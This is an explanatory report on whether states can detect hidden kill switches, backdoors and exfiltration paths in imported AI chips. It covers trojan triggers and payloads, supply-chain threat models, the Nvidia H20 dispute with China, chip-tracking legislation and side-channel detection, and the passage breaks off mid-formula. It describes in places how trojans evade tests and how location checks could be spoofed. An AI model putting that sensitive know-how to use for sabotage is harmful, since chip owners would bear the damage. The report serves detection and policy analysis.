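# Can a state detect hidden kill switches and backdoors in imported AI chips?

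## What a hidden function in an AI chip is and where it could sit

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, together with its memory and package. The best known are American company Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs). Few companies can design such chips, so most states that want them import them. Some of those states suspect that the chips contain functions the seller has not disclosed, such as a way to switch them off remotely or send data out.

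A buyer who wants to rule out a hidden function has to show that it is absent from a chip somebody else designed, which is harder than ordinary testing. *Hardware Trojan*, a set of University of Florida lecture slides (Tehranipoor, 2021), contrasts the two tasks. The search for bugs is bounded because engineers can check the chip against a specification that lists what it should do. No such list exists for all the unwanted things a chip might also do, so the search for malicious functions is unbounded. A chip can pass every test that its specification suggests and still contain a means of disabling it.

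### Trojans, triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, limits the term to intentional changes and classes unintended ones as faults. Its definition includes attacks that only remove or bypass circuits.

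Engineers divide a trojan into a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives a simple example in which the trigger is a logic gate that monitors several of the chip's input lines for one rare combination of ones and zeros. When that combination appears, the gate flips a switch, the payload, which connects sensitive data to one of the chip's outputs. With *n* input lines there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so a gate on 64 lines responds to one pattern out of roughly 18 billion billion. Normal use and factory tests are unlikely to produce that pattern by accident.

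*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes combinational triggers, which need certain signals to occur at the same moment, from sequential triggers, which need a series of events or a completed count. A counter can activate a trojan at roughly a chosen time, and Tehranipoor calls such a trojan a time bomb. Sisejkovic and colleagues also describe triggers that respond to temperature, the aging of the device or a radio signal picked up by an antenna. Some trojans have no trigger and are active whenever the chip has power.

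An importing state will care most about what the payload does, and three terms cover most of the possibilities:

- A kill switch is a function by which someone other than the owner can disable or degrade a chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe one in a processor's decoder, the circuit that interprets instructions: after a particular sequence of instructions arrives, the processor stops executing anything.
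- A backdoor is undisclosed access to a chip's functions or data. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, designed one for Ibex, a small processor core, which allows a program to gain privileges it should not have.
- An exfiltration path is any route by which data could leave the owner's system without permission. The switch that connects sensitive data to an output is an example. So is an ordinary network cable, if software on the machine sends more over it than the owner has agreed to.

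The terms "kill switch" and "backdoor" overlap in practice. A backdoor into the part of a chip that manages the rest could let someone stop the chip or read its memory.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues) dates the first public discussion of hardware trojans to the US Department of Defense in 2005. Researchers have since designed many trojans and built some into real chips. In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case outside the laboratory. They mention one prominent allegation, about a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an incoming air strike, but the role of trojans in that failure is speculation. They also ask whether a company that found an infected chip would tell anyone, given the harm to its business. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that trojans are rare.

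### The parts of an accelerator

Nvidia's H100 is a useful example. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which also includes the H200 and the H20, a cut-down version made for the Chinese market. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025.

The compute die at the center of the H100 is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Nvidia (2022) reports that it has an area of 814 square millimeters, contains 80 billion transistors, and is made with 4N, a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC customized for Nvidia. An outsider can check the area from a photograph. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports that a chip enthusiast did this and got about 823 square millimeters, which includes the thin margins between neighboring dies on a wafer. It is harder to check what the transistors do. Each square millimeter holds about 98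 million of them on average, so a trojan of a thousand transistors would cover some 10 square micrometers, or one part in 80 million of the die. It could halt calculations, introduce small errors into their results, or copy data to somewhere it should not go.

Circuits with no apparent use are also normal. The full die design of Nvidia's H100 has 144 processor blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, but the version for large servers uses 132 of them. That version also uses 50 of the 60 megabytes of on-chip cache and 10 of the 12 memory controllers. Chipmakers routinely leave parts of a die unused so that they can sell dies with a few defects. If an inspector found idle circuitry in an H100, it would most likely be one of these spare parts.

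Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the die in the same package and hold 80 gigabytes in total. Each stack consists of memory dies on a base die that has its own logic. During a calculation, the stacks hold the AI model's weights and the data it works on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of the H100, points out that the weights and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them. A hidden function in the memory could corrupt or expose them.

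The package holds the die and the memory together and connects them to the board. An extra component inside it, such as a small antenna, could receive a trigger signal or transmit data. Gu and colleagues judge that dense wiring and protective layers make a modern GPU package very hard to open and probe without ruining the silicon. This helps protect an owner from thieves, but it also hinders inspectors.

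The GPU also contains several small control processors that its users never program, each of which runs firmware, the low-level software of such processors. Gu and colleagues describe three that matter for security:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts early. It checks Nvidia's digital signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor before it lets that firmware run.
- The GPU System Processor then sets up the chip and manages its resources.
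- SEC2 alone can read a unique identity key that the manufacturer burns into the silicon. It appears to produce the signed reports by which a GPU proves to a remote party that it is genuine.

Firmware on these processors could refuse to start the chip after a certain date or respond to undocumented commands. Gu and colleagues experimented on eight H100s but could not fully determine from outside how the processors divide their work. An Nvidia talk attributed the reports to the Foundation Security Processor, while Nvidia's patents attribute them to SEC2.

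The package sits on a circuit board. According to HotHardware, most of the board in the version for large servers is power circuitry for a chip that can draw up to 700 watts, and a proprietary connector joins the board to the server. A hidden part on the board could cut the chip's power or interfere with signals on their way to it. Press reports have alleged such implants on server boards.

Administrators can monitor and restart the server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the server's main operating system is off. Gu and colleagues list this controller as one interface through which an attacker could reach the GPU's configuration. A hidden function in it could let an outsider shut down the GPU or enter the system through the management network.

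The driver is the software on the host computer that passes work to the GPU. Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs inside the operating system's kernel, but not of the part that AI programs call directly. A hidden function in the driver could read whatever the owner sends to the GPU, and it would run on a machine that often has a network connection.

The H100 has no network connection of its own. Nvidia documents two main links for moving data off the chip: PCIe, the standard link to the host computer, which carries 128 gigabytes a second in total, and NVLink, Nvidia's link to other GPUs, which carries 900. Data collected by a trojan in the die would have to pass through the host, a network device or a radio to reach anyone outside. A kill switch needs much less communication with the outside world, and one triggered by a counter needs none.

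### From hardware code to a finished server

Nvidia designs the H100, and other companies make it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) warns that depending on third parties to manufacture, assemble, test and package its products reduces the company's control over their quality and delivery. The report also describes a supply chain concentrated in Asia.

A chip begins as hardware code, text in a language such as Verilog that describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements. The chip's designer writes much of this code and buys some blocks ready-made from other firms. A software tool converts the code into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic elements and the connections between them. These elements are standard cells, small ready-made logic blocks such as inverters, taken from a library that matches the factory's process. Other tools place the cells, route the wires and produce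 the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually as a GDSII file. Some companies do all this themselves, while others hand the code or the netlist to an outside design house.

Up to this point the chip exists only as files, so anyone who can edit them can change the design. The layout then goes to the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry, or a mask shop working for it, turns the layout into masks, which are patterned plates used to print each layer onto a silicon wafer with light. After processing, the foundry or a packaging firm cuts the wafer into dies and mounts them in packages with their memory. Contract manufacturers put the packages on boards, server makers install the boards, and distributors deliver the machines.

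Sisejkovic and colleagues score the opportunities for tampering along this chain by effort and impact. Effort is *E* = κ/τ, where κ is the difficulty of understanding the design in its current form, from 1 for hardware code to 5 for a finished device. The value of τ is 1 in a trusted setting and 2 in an untrusted one, where nobody is watching the attacker. Impact is *I* = τ·δ, where δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 if not.

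| Form of the chip | Who holds it | Example of tampering | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware code | Designer (trusted) | Rogue employee adds a trojan | 1 | 2 |
| Hardware code | Outside design house | Employee adds a trojan | 0.5 | 4 |
| Netlist | Outside design house | Design software inserts a trojan | 1 | 4 |
| Layout | Foundry | Employee edits the drawing | 1.5 | 4 |
| Silicon | Foundry | Employee changes the chemical doping of transistors | 2 | 4 |
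| Finished chip | Assembly firm | Employee adds an antenna to the package | 2 | 2 |
| Finished device | Equipment maker or distributor | Employee swaps in an altered device | 2.5 | 2 |

These scores are a ranking based on expert judgment, not on measurement. In the ranking, tampering gets harder as the chip gets closer to the customer. This is plausible because the attacker has to work backward from geometry or silicon to find out what the circuits do.

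The study assumes the designer is trusted and expressly excludes the case of a client who cannot trust the design's owner. That is the case that matters to an importing state, and the same formulas can be used to score it. Setting τ = 2 for the designer gives tampering with the hardware code an effort of 0.5 and an impact of 4, the same as the easiest and most damaging entry in the table. The effort score is probably still too high, since designers don't need to reverse-engineer their own work.

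An attack can also involve several points in the supply chain. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a cooperative attack in which an employee of the designer reveals what the chip is for, a design house adds a trojan that responds to radio signals, an assembly firm fits the antenna, and an insider at the customer installs the chip in the right machine. Academic work usually assumes a single culprit, but a buyer worried about a foreign government has less reason to assume this, because a government may have influence over several of these companies at once.

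### Untrusted foundry and untrusted designer

Hardware security research distinguishes two threat models by whom the inspector can trust. In the untrusted-foundry model, the design is clean but the factory may alter it, while in the untrusted-designer model, the design may already contain the hidden function.

Tehranipoor reproduces a more detailed scheme with three parties: the vendor of ready-made blocks, the company that develops the chip, and the foundry. Each is either trusted or untrusted, which gives seven combinations with at least one untrusted party. For a commercial off-the-shelf component, the scheme lists all three as untrusted. This case applies to a state that imports H100s and suspects that a foreign government interfered in their design or production.

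Much of the published work concerns the foundry because the customers for this research have mostly been chip designers who send their layouts abroad. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is benign when it leaves the design house and that the attacker, perhaps a single foundry employee, tampers with the files or masks afterward. They also assume the attacker can only swap one standard cell for another from the same library because, they argue, no practical defense would work against a foundry that could do anything it liked.

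A foundry attacker also faces physical obstacles. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) lists three ways to alter a layout: adding, substituting or removing components. An attacker who adds components must find empty space on a crowded die and wire them to a signal that matters for security, and both steps are difficult in someone else's finished layout. A designer can reserve the space and plan the wiring from the start.

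The largest difference, however, is what the inspector can compare the chip with. A golden reference is a chip, layout or measurement known to be clean and used as the standard for others. The untrusted-foundry model assumes that one exists, because the designer still has the layout file and has reason to trust it. Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of chips with their design files in this way. Any mismatch is suspicious whatever its purpose, so the inspector does not have to understand the circuit.

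If the designer of an accelerator wrote a kill switch into the hardware code, the design tools would carry it into the netlist and the layout, and an honest foundry would reproduce it in every die. The chips would match the layout file and each other, so an inspection that compared them would correctly find no differences but would not reveal the kill switch.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, reaches the same conclusion for states that want to check each other's AI activities. If the designer is untrusted, an inspector has to establish both that the hardware matches its claimed design and that the claimed design contains no backdoor. The paper adds that designers could abuse their usual authority to sign firmware updates, and that an untrusted designer might misstate a chip's performance.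 It says these problems may be solvable. Several security experts interviewed for the paper said this scenario, in which designers, manufacturers and operators might all work together against the inspector, differs from those they usually study.

Tehranipoor suggests that the specification might replace a golden model as the reference for checking a design from an untrusted vendor. The buyer would need a specification detailed enough to check circuits against, but Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia has not publicly defined many technical details of the H100's security system.

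A state could also compare its chips with units sold elsewhere. If a seller, foundry or shipper had altered only the units bound for that state, the comparison could reveal the difference. This gives the state some chance of finding a hidden function even if it doesn't trust the chip's designer. The method fails if every unit has the same hidden function, and it is less useful for a model made for a single market, as the H20 was, because there are fewer chips elsewhere to compare it with.

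*Trusted Electronic Systems with Untrusted COTS* observes that most detection methods assume a golden (known-clean) design or chip is available, and that this is impractical for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls golden-model methods unrealistic in modern supply chains and proposes looking for anomalies in a chip's electromagnetic emissions without any reference. Methods like these don't need a clean chip, but they assume that a trojan's activity will stand out from the rest of the chip's behavior.

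### Backdoors, flaws and unwelcome features

A buyer who finds an unexpected function still has to work out what it is. Chips contain test circuits, for instance, which let engineers read a chip's internal state through a special port. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that manufacturers often encrypt this port or destroy it after testing so that the finished product does not leak sensitive data. An inspector who finds a working port may be looking at a backdoor that someone deliberately left open for later use, a port that someone forgot to close, or a port that the manual describes as a repair feature. The circuit is identical in all three cases, so the inspector would need evidence from outside the chip, such as design records or testimony, to tell them apart.

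An accidental flaw can do as much damage as a deliberate backdoor once an attacker knows about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of boot ROM, the first code that many chips run, which the factory often writes permanently into the silicon. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in Apple's boot ROM that no software update can remove. Whether such a flaw was deliberate hardly matters for the security of the owner's data, but it matters a great deal in a dispute between states, because an accusation of sabotage depends on intent. A careful saboteur could also disguise a backdoor as a common mistake.

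Remote functions that the seller documents are not hidden, though an owner may object to them strongly. Baker and colleagues discuss one such design, offline licensing, as a possible way to enforce international rules on AI. A chip would periodically submit a record of its work and would lose some of its functions if no confirmation came back in time. A government that had agreed to this would regard it as a safeguard, while an owner who had not agreed would regard it as a kill switch. Searching for hidden circuits does not help with a documented function. The owner needs to know whether the function is really off when the seller says it is, and whether it does anything that the manual leaves out.

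## The dispute over Nvidia's chips in China

### The summons

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, and asked the company for an explanation and supporting evidence.

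The CAC gave its reasons in a short notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The agency said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" as mature. It did not name these experts or identify a circuit, piece of firmware or test result that another laboratory could check.

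The point about US lawmakers was accurate. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a valid export license. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The CAC may have had this report in mind. However, Foster described the start-up lock as something for regulators to require in future, so his remarks are weak evidence that the H20 already had one.

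The summons also left Nvidia with the task of proving a negative, which no set of documents could do by itself.

Chinese authorities advised companies against using Nvidia's H20 chip without waiting for proof of a backdoor. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they sent notices to a range of firms discouraging its use, most strongly for government and national security work. The Trump administration had just reversed an effective US ban on selling the chip to China. The advice is weak evidence of a backdoor, since a government might also give it to get companies to buy Chinese chips.

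### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied within a day that its products have no backdoors allowing remote access or control, according to Qian (2025), *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, followed in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, he also argued against policymakers and commentators who wanted kill switches in GPUs to prevent misuse.

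Reber mainly argues that any kill switch is itself a vulnerability. It creates a single point of failure, because anyone who learns to operate it can disable the chip. If it is part of the hardware, the owner cannot remove it. He rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because that feature is optional software that the user controls.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to encrypted messages through a system of stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and he argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

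This is a good argument against building a kill switch, and it gives Nvidia a commercial reason not to build one, but it is much weaker evidence that none exists. A government could compel a company to add one, or an employee could add one without management's knowledge. If the kill switch obeyed only digitally signed commands, outsiders would find it hard to operate without the key. Whoever holds the key that signs Nvidia's firmware could also add a kill switch after a sale. The Clipper Chip differs from the alleged H20 backdoor in that the government had publicly announced its access, so researchers knew what to look for.

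OODA Loop's *Nvidia* summarizes a separate Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that US authorities had placed trackers in shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. Nvidia responded that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Both accounts could be true, since officials can hide a tracker in a shipment without Nvidia's help.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

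Senator Tom Cotton introduced the main US proposal on tracking, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025, about twelve weeks before the summons. It applies to advanced chips under US export controls and to computers that contain them. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in June 2026 as an amendment to a larger bill. The two texts differ on several points that matter to a foreign buyer.

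| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Required of exported chips | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Permitted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security | The same, with examples: site audits, attestations by a reliable company, location checks by signal |
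| Interference with the chip's operation | Commerce Department must study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips | No such study, and no instruction to require a kill switch |
| Physical changes to the chip | Not mentioned | No instruction to require them for location checks |

The study in the 2025 text could have led to a disabling function in exported chips, because the bill would have obliged the commerce secretary to require any mechanism from the study that the secretary judged appropriate. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to worry about what future American chips might contain, although the bill was not evidence about the H20s already on sale.

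Under an interpretive clause in the 2026 text, nothing in the section directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places.) The clause does not forbid the secretary to require a kill switch, and another clause preserves the secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. The text also provides for later assessments of any method the secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, after which the secretary could require further mechanisms.

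An exporter might comply without adding anything to the chip, for example through audits at the customer's data center. If the Commerce Department chose signal checks, the clause on physical changes suggests they would run in software or firmware. An inspector comparing the silicon of chips made before and after the law might then see no difference.

Either version would also let the secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. That record could be sensitive for an importing state even if nobody could use it to switch anything off.

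### Locating a chip by timing a signal

In the usual proposal for signal checks, as TechSpot describes it, a chip communicates with a remote server over a secure channel, and the server measures how long data takes to travel between them. The House text calls this ping-based location verification and the server a trusted landmark, meaning that its location is known.

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives *t* seconds after the server sends its question, and signals travel at speed *v*, then the chip's distance *d* satisfies

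*d* ≤ *v* · *t* / 2.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A more cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and get a limit of 1,500 kilometers. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, since the chip must lie within all the resulting circles.

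Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is near a server in an approved country, but a slow one may mean either that someone has moved the chip or that the network is busy. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to locate chips at the level of countries. It would be less reliable near borders, because a delay of one millisecond allows for 100 kilometers of fiber, more than enough to cross from Singapore into Malaysia.

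The server must also verify that the reply comes from the right chip, which the chip can prove by signing its answer with a secret key that only it holds. Relaying the question to a smuggled chip in another country does not defeat the check, because the relay adds travel time. But an owner who extracted the key could use it in a different device placed near the server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes a draft of the bill for not specifying how to verify location once someone has broken the chip's secure hardware, or what penalty applies to users who fake the signals.

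An owner can also stop the replies by cutting the chip's network access. Unless the chip needs a successful check to run, it keeps working, and the authorities learn only that it has stopped replying.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of the bill point first to the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that the technology is ready. It reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Since chips already send out readings of their temperature and power use, the Center expects that adding location will require little technical change.

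The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect, a demand the Center for AI Safety calls a Catch-22. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a prototype can show that timing works on an H100 without showing how often it would wrongly flag honest customers across hundreds of thousands of chips.

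CSIS, a Washington think tank, also objects that badly designed controls could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on. The H20 dispute supports this concern, because the CAC cited the lawmakers' proposals in its case against Nvidia.

The bill was not law as of early December 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) wrote on November 18 that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Rehman wrote that the final text was due in December. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the Senate Banking Committee's chair had backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, and that committee members wanted those bills included in the defense bill.

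### Foster's account and Fleet Intelligence

In an interview published on November 12, 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately accepted that chip tracking was feasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview. According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but when technical safeguards came up they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

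This is one lawmaker's recollection, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, but it fits the statement that the Center for AI Safety attributes to Nvidia. It concerns the bill's location requirements and is not an admission that Nvidia can shut chips down remotely. Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid license before it could connect. Like offline licensing, this would amount to a publicly known kill switch.

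On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia had introduced the software in December 2025 so that customers could monitor the performance of their chips across data centers, and had told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. By the time of the new requirement, the software covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

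Nvidia now describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses communication delays and server telemetry (automatic readings of the servers' condition). It therefore seems to include a form of the timing check that the industry association called potentially infeasible eight months earlier.

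Nvidia's tone on smuggling had also changed. In October, the company had dismissed the diversion of controlled chips as "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already had. On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

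The requirement is consistent with Reber's denial, since Fleet Intelligence is not secret and, as Nvidia describes it, is not a way to disable chips. But Reber had defended monitoring software as something that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. A neocloud that must accept the software to do business with Nvidia knows about it but has little choice about consenting.

### Possible, disclosed and concealed functions

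The dispute involves three claims, and evidence for one does not settle the others. The claim that remote control is possible is well supported. Prototypes have verified the locations of H100s, and a company that controls a chip's firmware could in principle write a version that stops the chip from starting.

Nvidia has disclosed a tracking function in Fleet Intelligence, its software for managing data centers. But it announced the software more than four months after the summons, and the software's existence does not show that the H20s on sale in July 2025 could report their location to anyone.

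The claim that the H20 contains a concealed function needs evidence from the chip or its firmware. The CAC's notice offered none, and Nvidia's denial is not a test result. Persuasive evidence would identify a specific trigger and its effect. If the CAC published such details, other H20 owners could check their own chips for the same function.

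## Testing and measuring a working chip

An inspector can examine an imported AI chip without opening it. Functional testing means giving the chip inputs and checking its outputs. Side-channel measurement means recording physical effects of its activity, such as power draw, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Because neither method damages the chip, a state could in principle use both on every unit it buys. Both work far better on an active trojan than on a dormant one, whose trigger has not yet occurred.

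### What factory tests check

Chipmakers test chips for manufacturing defects before shipping them. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains that engineers generate the test inputs from the trojan-free netlist, typically to catch a specific kind of fault, such as a wire stuck at zero or a signal that arrives late. A chip with that fault should give a wrong answer to at least one input. A dormant trojan leaves the circuits around it working normally, so the chip gives the right answers and passes.

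Design software calculates a factory test's expected outputs from the netlist. If an untrusted designer has put a trojan in the netlist, those outputs account for it, so even a test that happened to activate the trojan would produce the expected output.

Many chips contain scan chains, which link the internal storage elements so that engineers can load and read them through a test port. Scan chains give a tester much more control over the chip's internal state than the ordinary inputs do. But *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, cites a warning from Wolff and colleagues that an attacker can design a trojan to switch off in test mode. A tester therefore has to run the chip in normal mode too, with less control over its internal state.

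Chips can also test themselves with a built-in self-test, in which one circuit generates a fixed series of inputs and another compresses the outputs into a short number called a signature, which the chip compares with a stored value. With an *n*-bit signature, a faulty circuit has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing the right one by accident. An attacker who knows the inputs can exploit this by simulating altered circuits until one gives the right signature. Dubrova and colleagues estimate that this takes about two billion simulations for a typical 32-bit signature, which is feasible. They cite a 2013 demonstration by Becker and colleagues, in which an altered random-number generator passed both its self-test and standard tests of randomness. Someone who knew about the alteration had to guess only 32 bits of its output instead of 128.

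Dubrova and colleagues propose making the test inputs depend on a key that the user, or someone the user trusts, programs into the chip after manufacture, so that the foundry could not know the inputs and prepare for them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* says that ordinary tests can detect trojans of this kind, which alter existing transistors without adding any. Both views can be right if the testers use inputs that the attacker did not plan for. Neither kind of test helps much against an untrusted designer, who also designs the self-test and could make it report success every time.

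### Trying every trigger

A buyer could instead try to activate the trojan. At a billion trials a second, one chip would take about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit trigger. Ten thousand chips sharing the work would finish in three weeks, but an attacker can easily prevent this by making the trigger longer. With 32 more bits, the same chips would need about 250 million years.

These figures apply when the tester can set the wires the trojan monitors to any value. Those wires may be deep inside the chip, where the tester controls them only indirectly, and UNM notes that an attacker is likely to choose wires that are hard to control or observe. If the trigger condition occurs in any given clock cycle with probability *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* − 1 cycles. Suppose a trigger needs eight independent signals to be on at once, and each is on in one clock cycle in a thousand. Then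 *p* is 10⁻²⁴, and a chip running at a billion cycles a second would take about 32 million years on average to activate the trojan by chance.

The tester also has to notice when the trojan activates. Wolff and colleagues distinguish inputs that only activate a trojan from inputs that also carry its effect to an output where the tester can see it. Their method searches the netlist for rare combinations of signals and generates inputs to produce them. They say it can detect most small trojans with combinational triggers. A buyer without the netlist cannot run this search.

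Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021) list two other classes of trojan, sequential and analog. If a sequential trigger needs two 64-bit values in the right order, the number of possibilities rises to 2¹²⁸. A counter is harder to test because no input can speed it up. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes 2.3 years to fill, so a kill switch triggered by one would pass any acceptance test a buyer could reasonably run. Analog triggers respond to a physical quantity such as voltage, which a list of ones and zeros does not describe.

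### Building a fingerprint

A dormant trojan is still made of transistors, and these affect the chip's power draw. UNM gives the power as

*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*) · *f* · *N* + *IV*,

where *V* is the supply voltage, *C* the capacitance that the chip charges as it switches, *Q* the charge that leaks straight through a gate during a switch, *f* the clock frequency and *N* the amount of switching. The last term is leakage: a current *I* flows even through idle transistors. A dormant trojan adds to *I*, and the part of it that monitors signals for the trigger may also add to *N*. Slowing the clock shrinks the first term, which makes leakage a larger share of the total.

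Agrawal and colleagues used such effects in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), which UNM calls the seminal detection method. It has four steps:

1. Run a few chips on a fixed set of inputs and record a side channel, such as power.
2. Work out statistically how the recordings vary from chip to chip. The result is the fingerprint of the chip family.
3. Take those few chips apart and compare them with the original masks to confirm that they were clean.
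4. Run every other chip on the same inputs and flag any whose recording falls outside the fingerprint.

The researchers tested the method on simulated power traces from circuits for AES and RSA, two encryption algorithms. The trojans ranged from 10% to 0.01% of the chip's size. Some trojans counted clock cycles, and others compared signals with a set value. To imitate the differences between real chips, the researchers varied the circuits' properties by up to 2%, 5% or 7.5%. Total power did not reveal the smallest trojans, so the researchers used a statistical technique to look for features of the trace in which a trojan stands out from the normal variation. This detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip.

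Dubrova and colleagues treat this range as the typical limit of side-channel analysis. In an H100 with 80 billion transistors, one part in 10,000 is 8 million transistors, so a trojan of a thousand transistors would be 8,000 times too small to detect. A tester could improve the odds by running one of the chip's 144 processor blocks at a time. Each has at most about 560 million transistors, which would lower the limit to about 56,000. But the idle blocks would keep leaking current, and the trojan would still be too small.

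Signal delays can also serve as a fingerprint, because an extra gate connected to a wire slows the signals on it. In 2008, Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean and 800 infected versions of a circuit for DES, an older encryption algorithm. They calculated 10,432 signal delays for each version, reduced them to three main components, and drew a boundary around the clean versions. The smallest trojans took up 0.13% of the circuit.

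In 2010, Aarestad and colleagues tested a power-based method on 45 chips made in an IBM 65 nm process. Each chip had 4,000 places where they could switch on an artificial trojan current. They measured each chip's idle current at four supply points at once. A trojan draws more current from the nearest points, so comparing the points helps distinguish a trojan from a chip that leaks more everywhere. The artificial currents ranged from 8 to 62 microamperes, and the researchers detected more of them after correcting for electrical differences between the chips.

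An importing state would find this much harder. The researchers could switch their trojans off, which gave them a perfect clean reference, and they had themselves built the calibration circuits into the chips. Accelerators also draw far larger currents. An H100 that uses 700 watts at about 1 volt draws some 700 amperes, nearly 90 million times the smallest current in the experiment. Its idle current is lower, but would still be far larger than the current drawn by such a trojan.

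### Measurement noise and differences between chips

Suppose a chip draws 1 ampere when idle, a trojan adds 10 microamperes, and each measurement has a random error of 1 milliampere. Averaging *N* measurements divides the error by √*N*, so a million measurements reduce it to 1 microampere, a tenth of the trojan's current.

Unfortunately, two chips of the same design never draw exactly the same current, because manufacturing varies slightly across a wafer and from one wafer to the next. The spread that a tester sees when comparing chips is

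σ = √(σ_chip² + σ_noise² / *N*).

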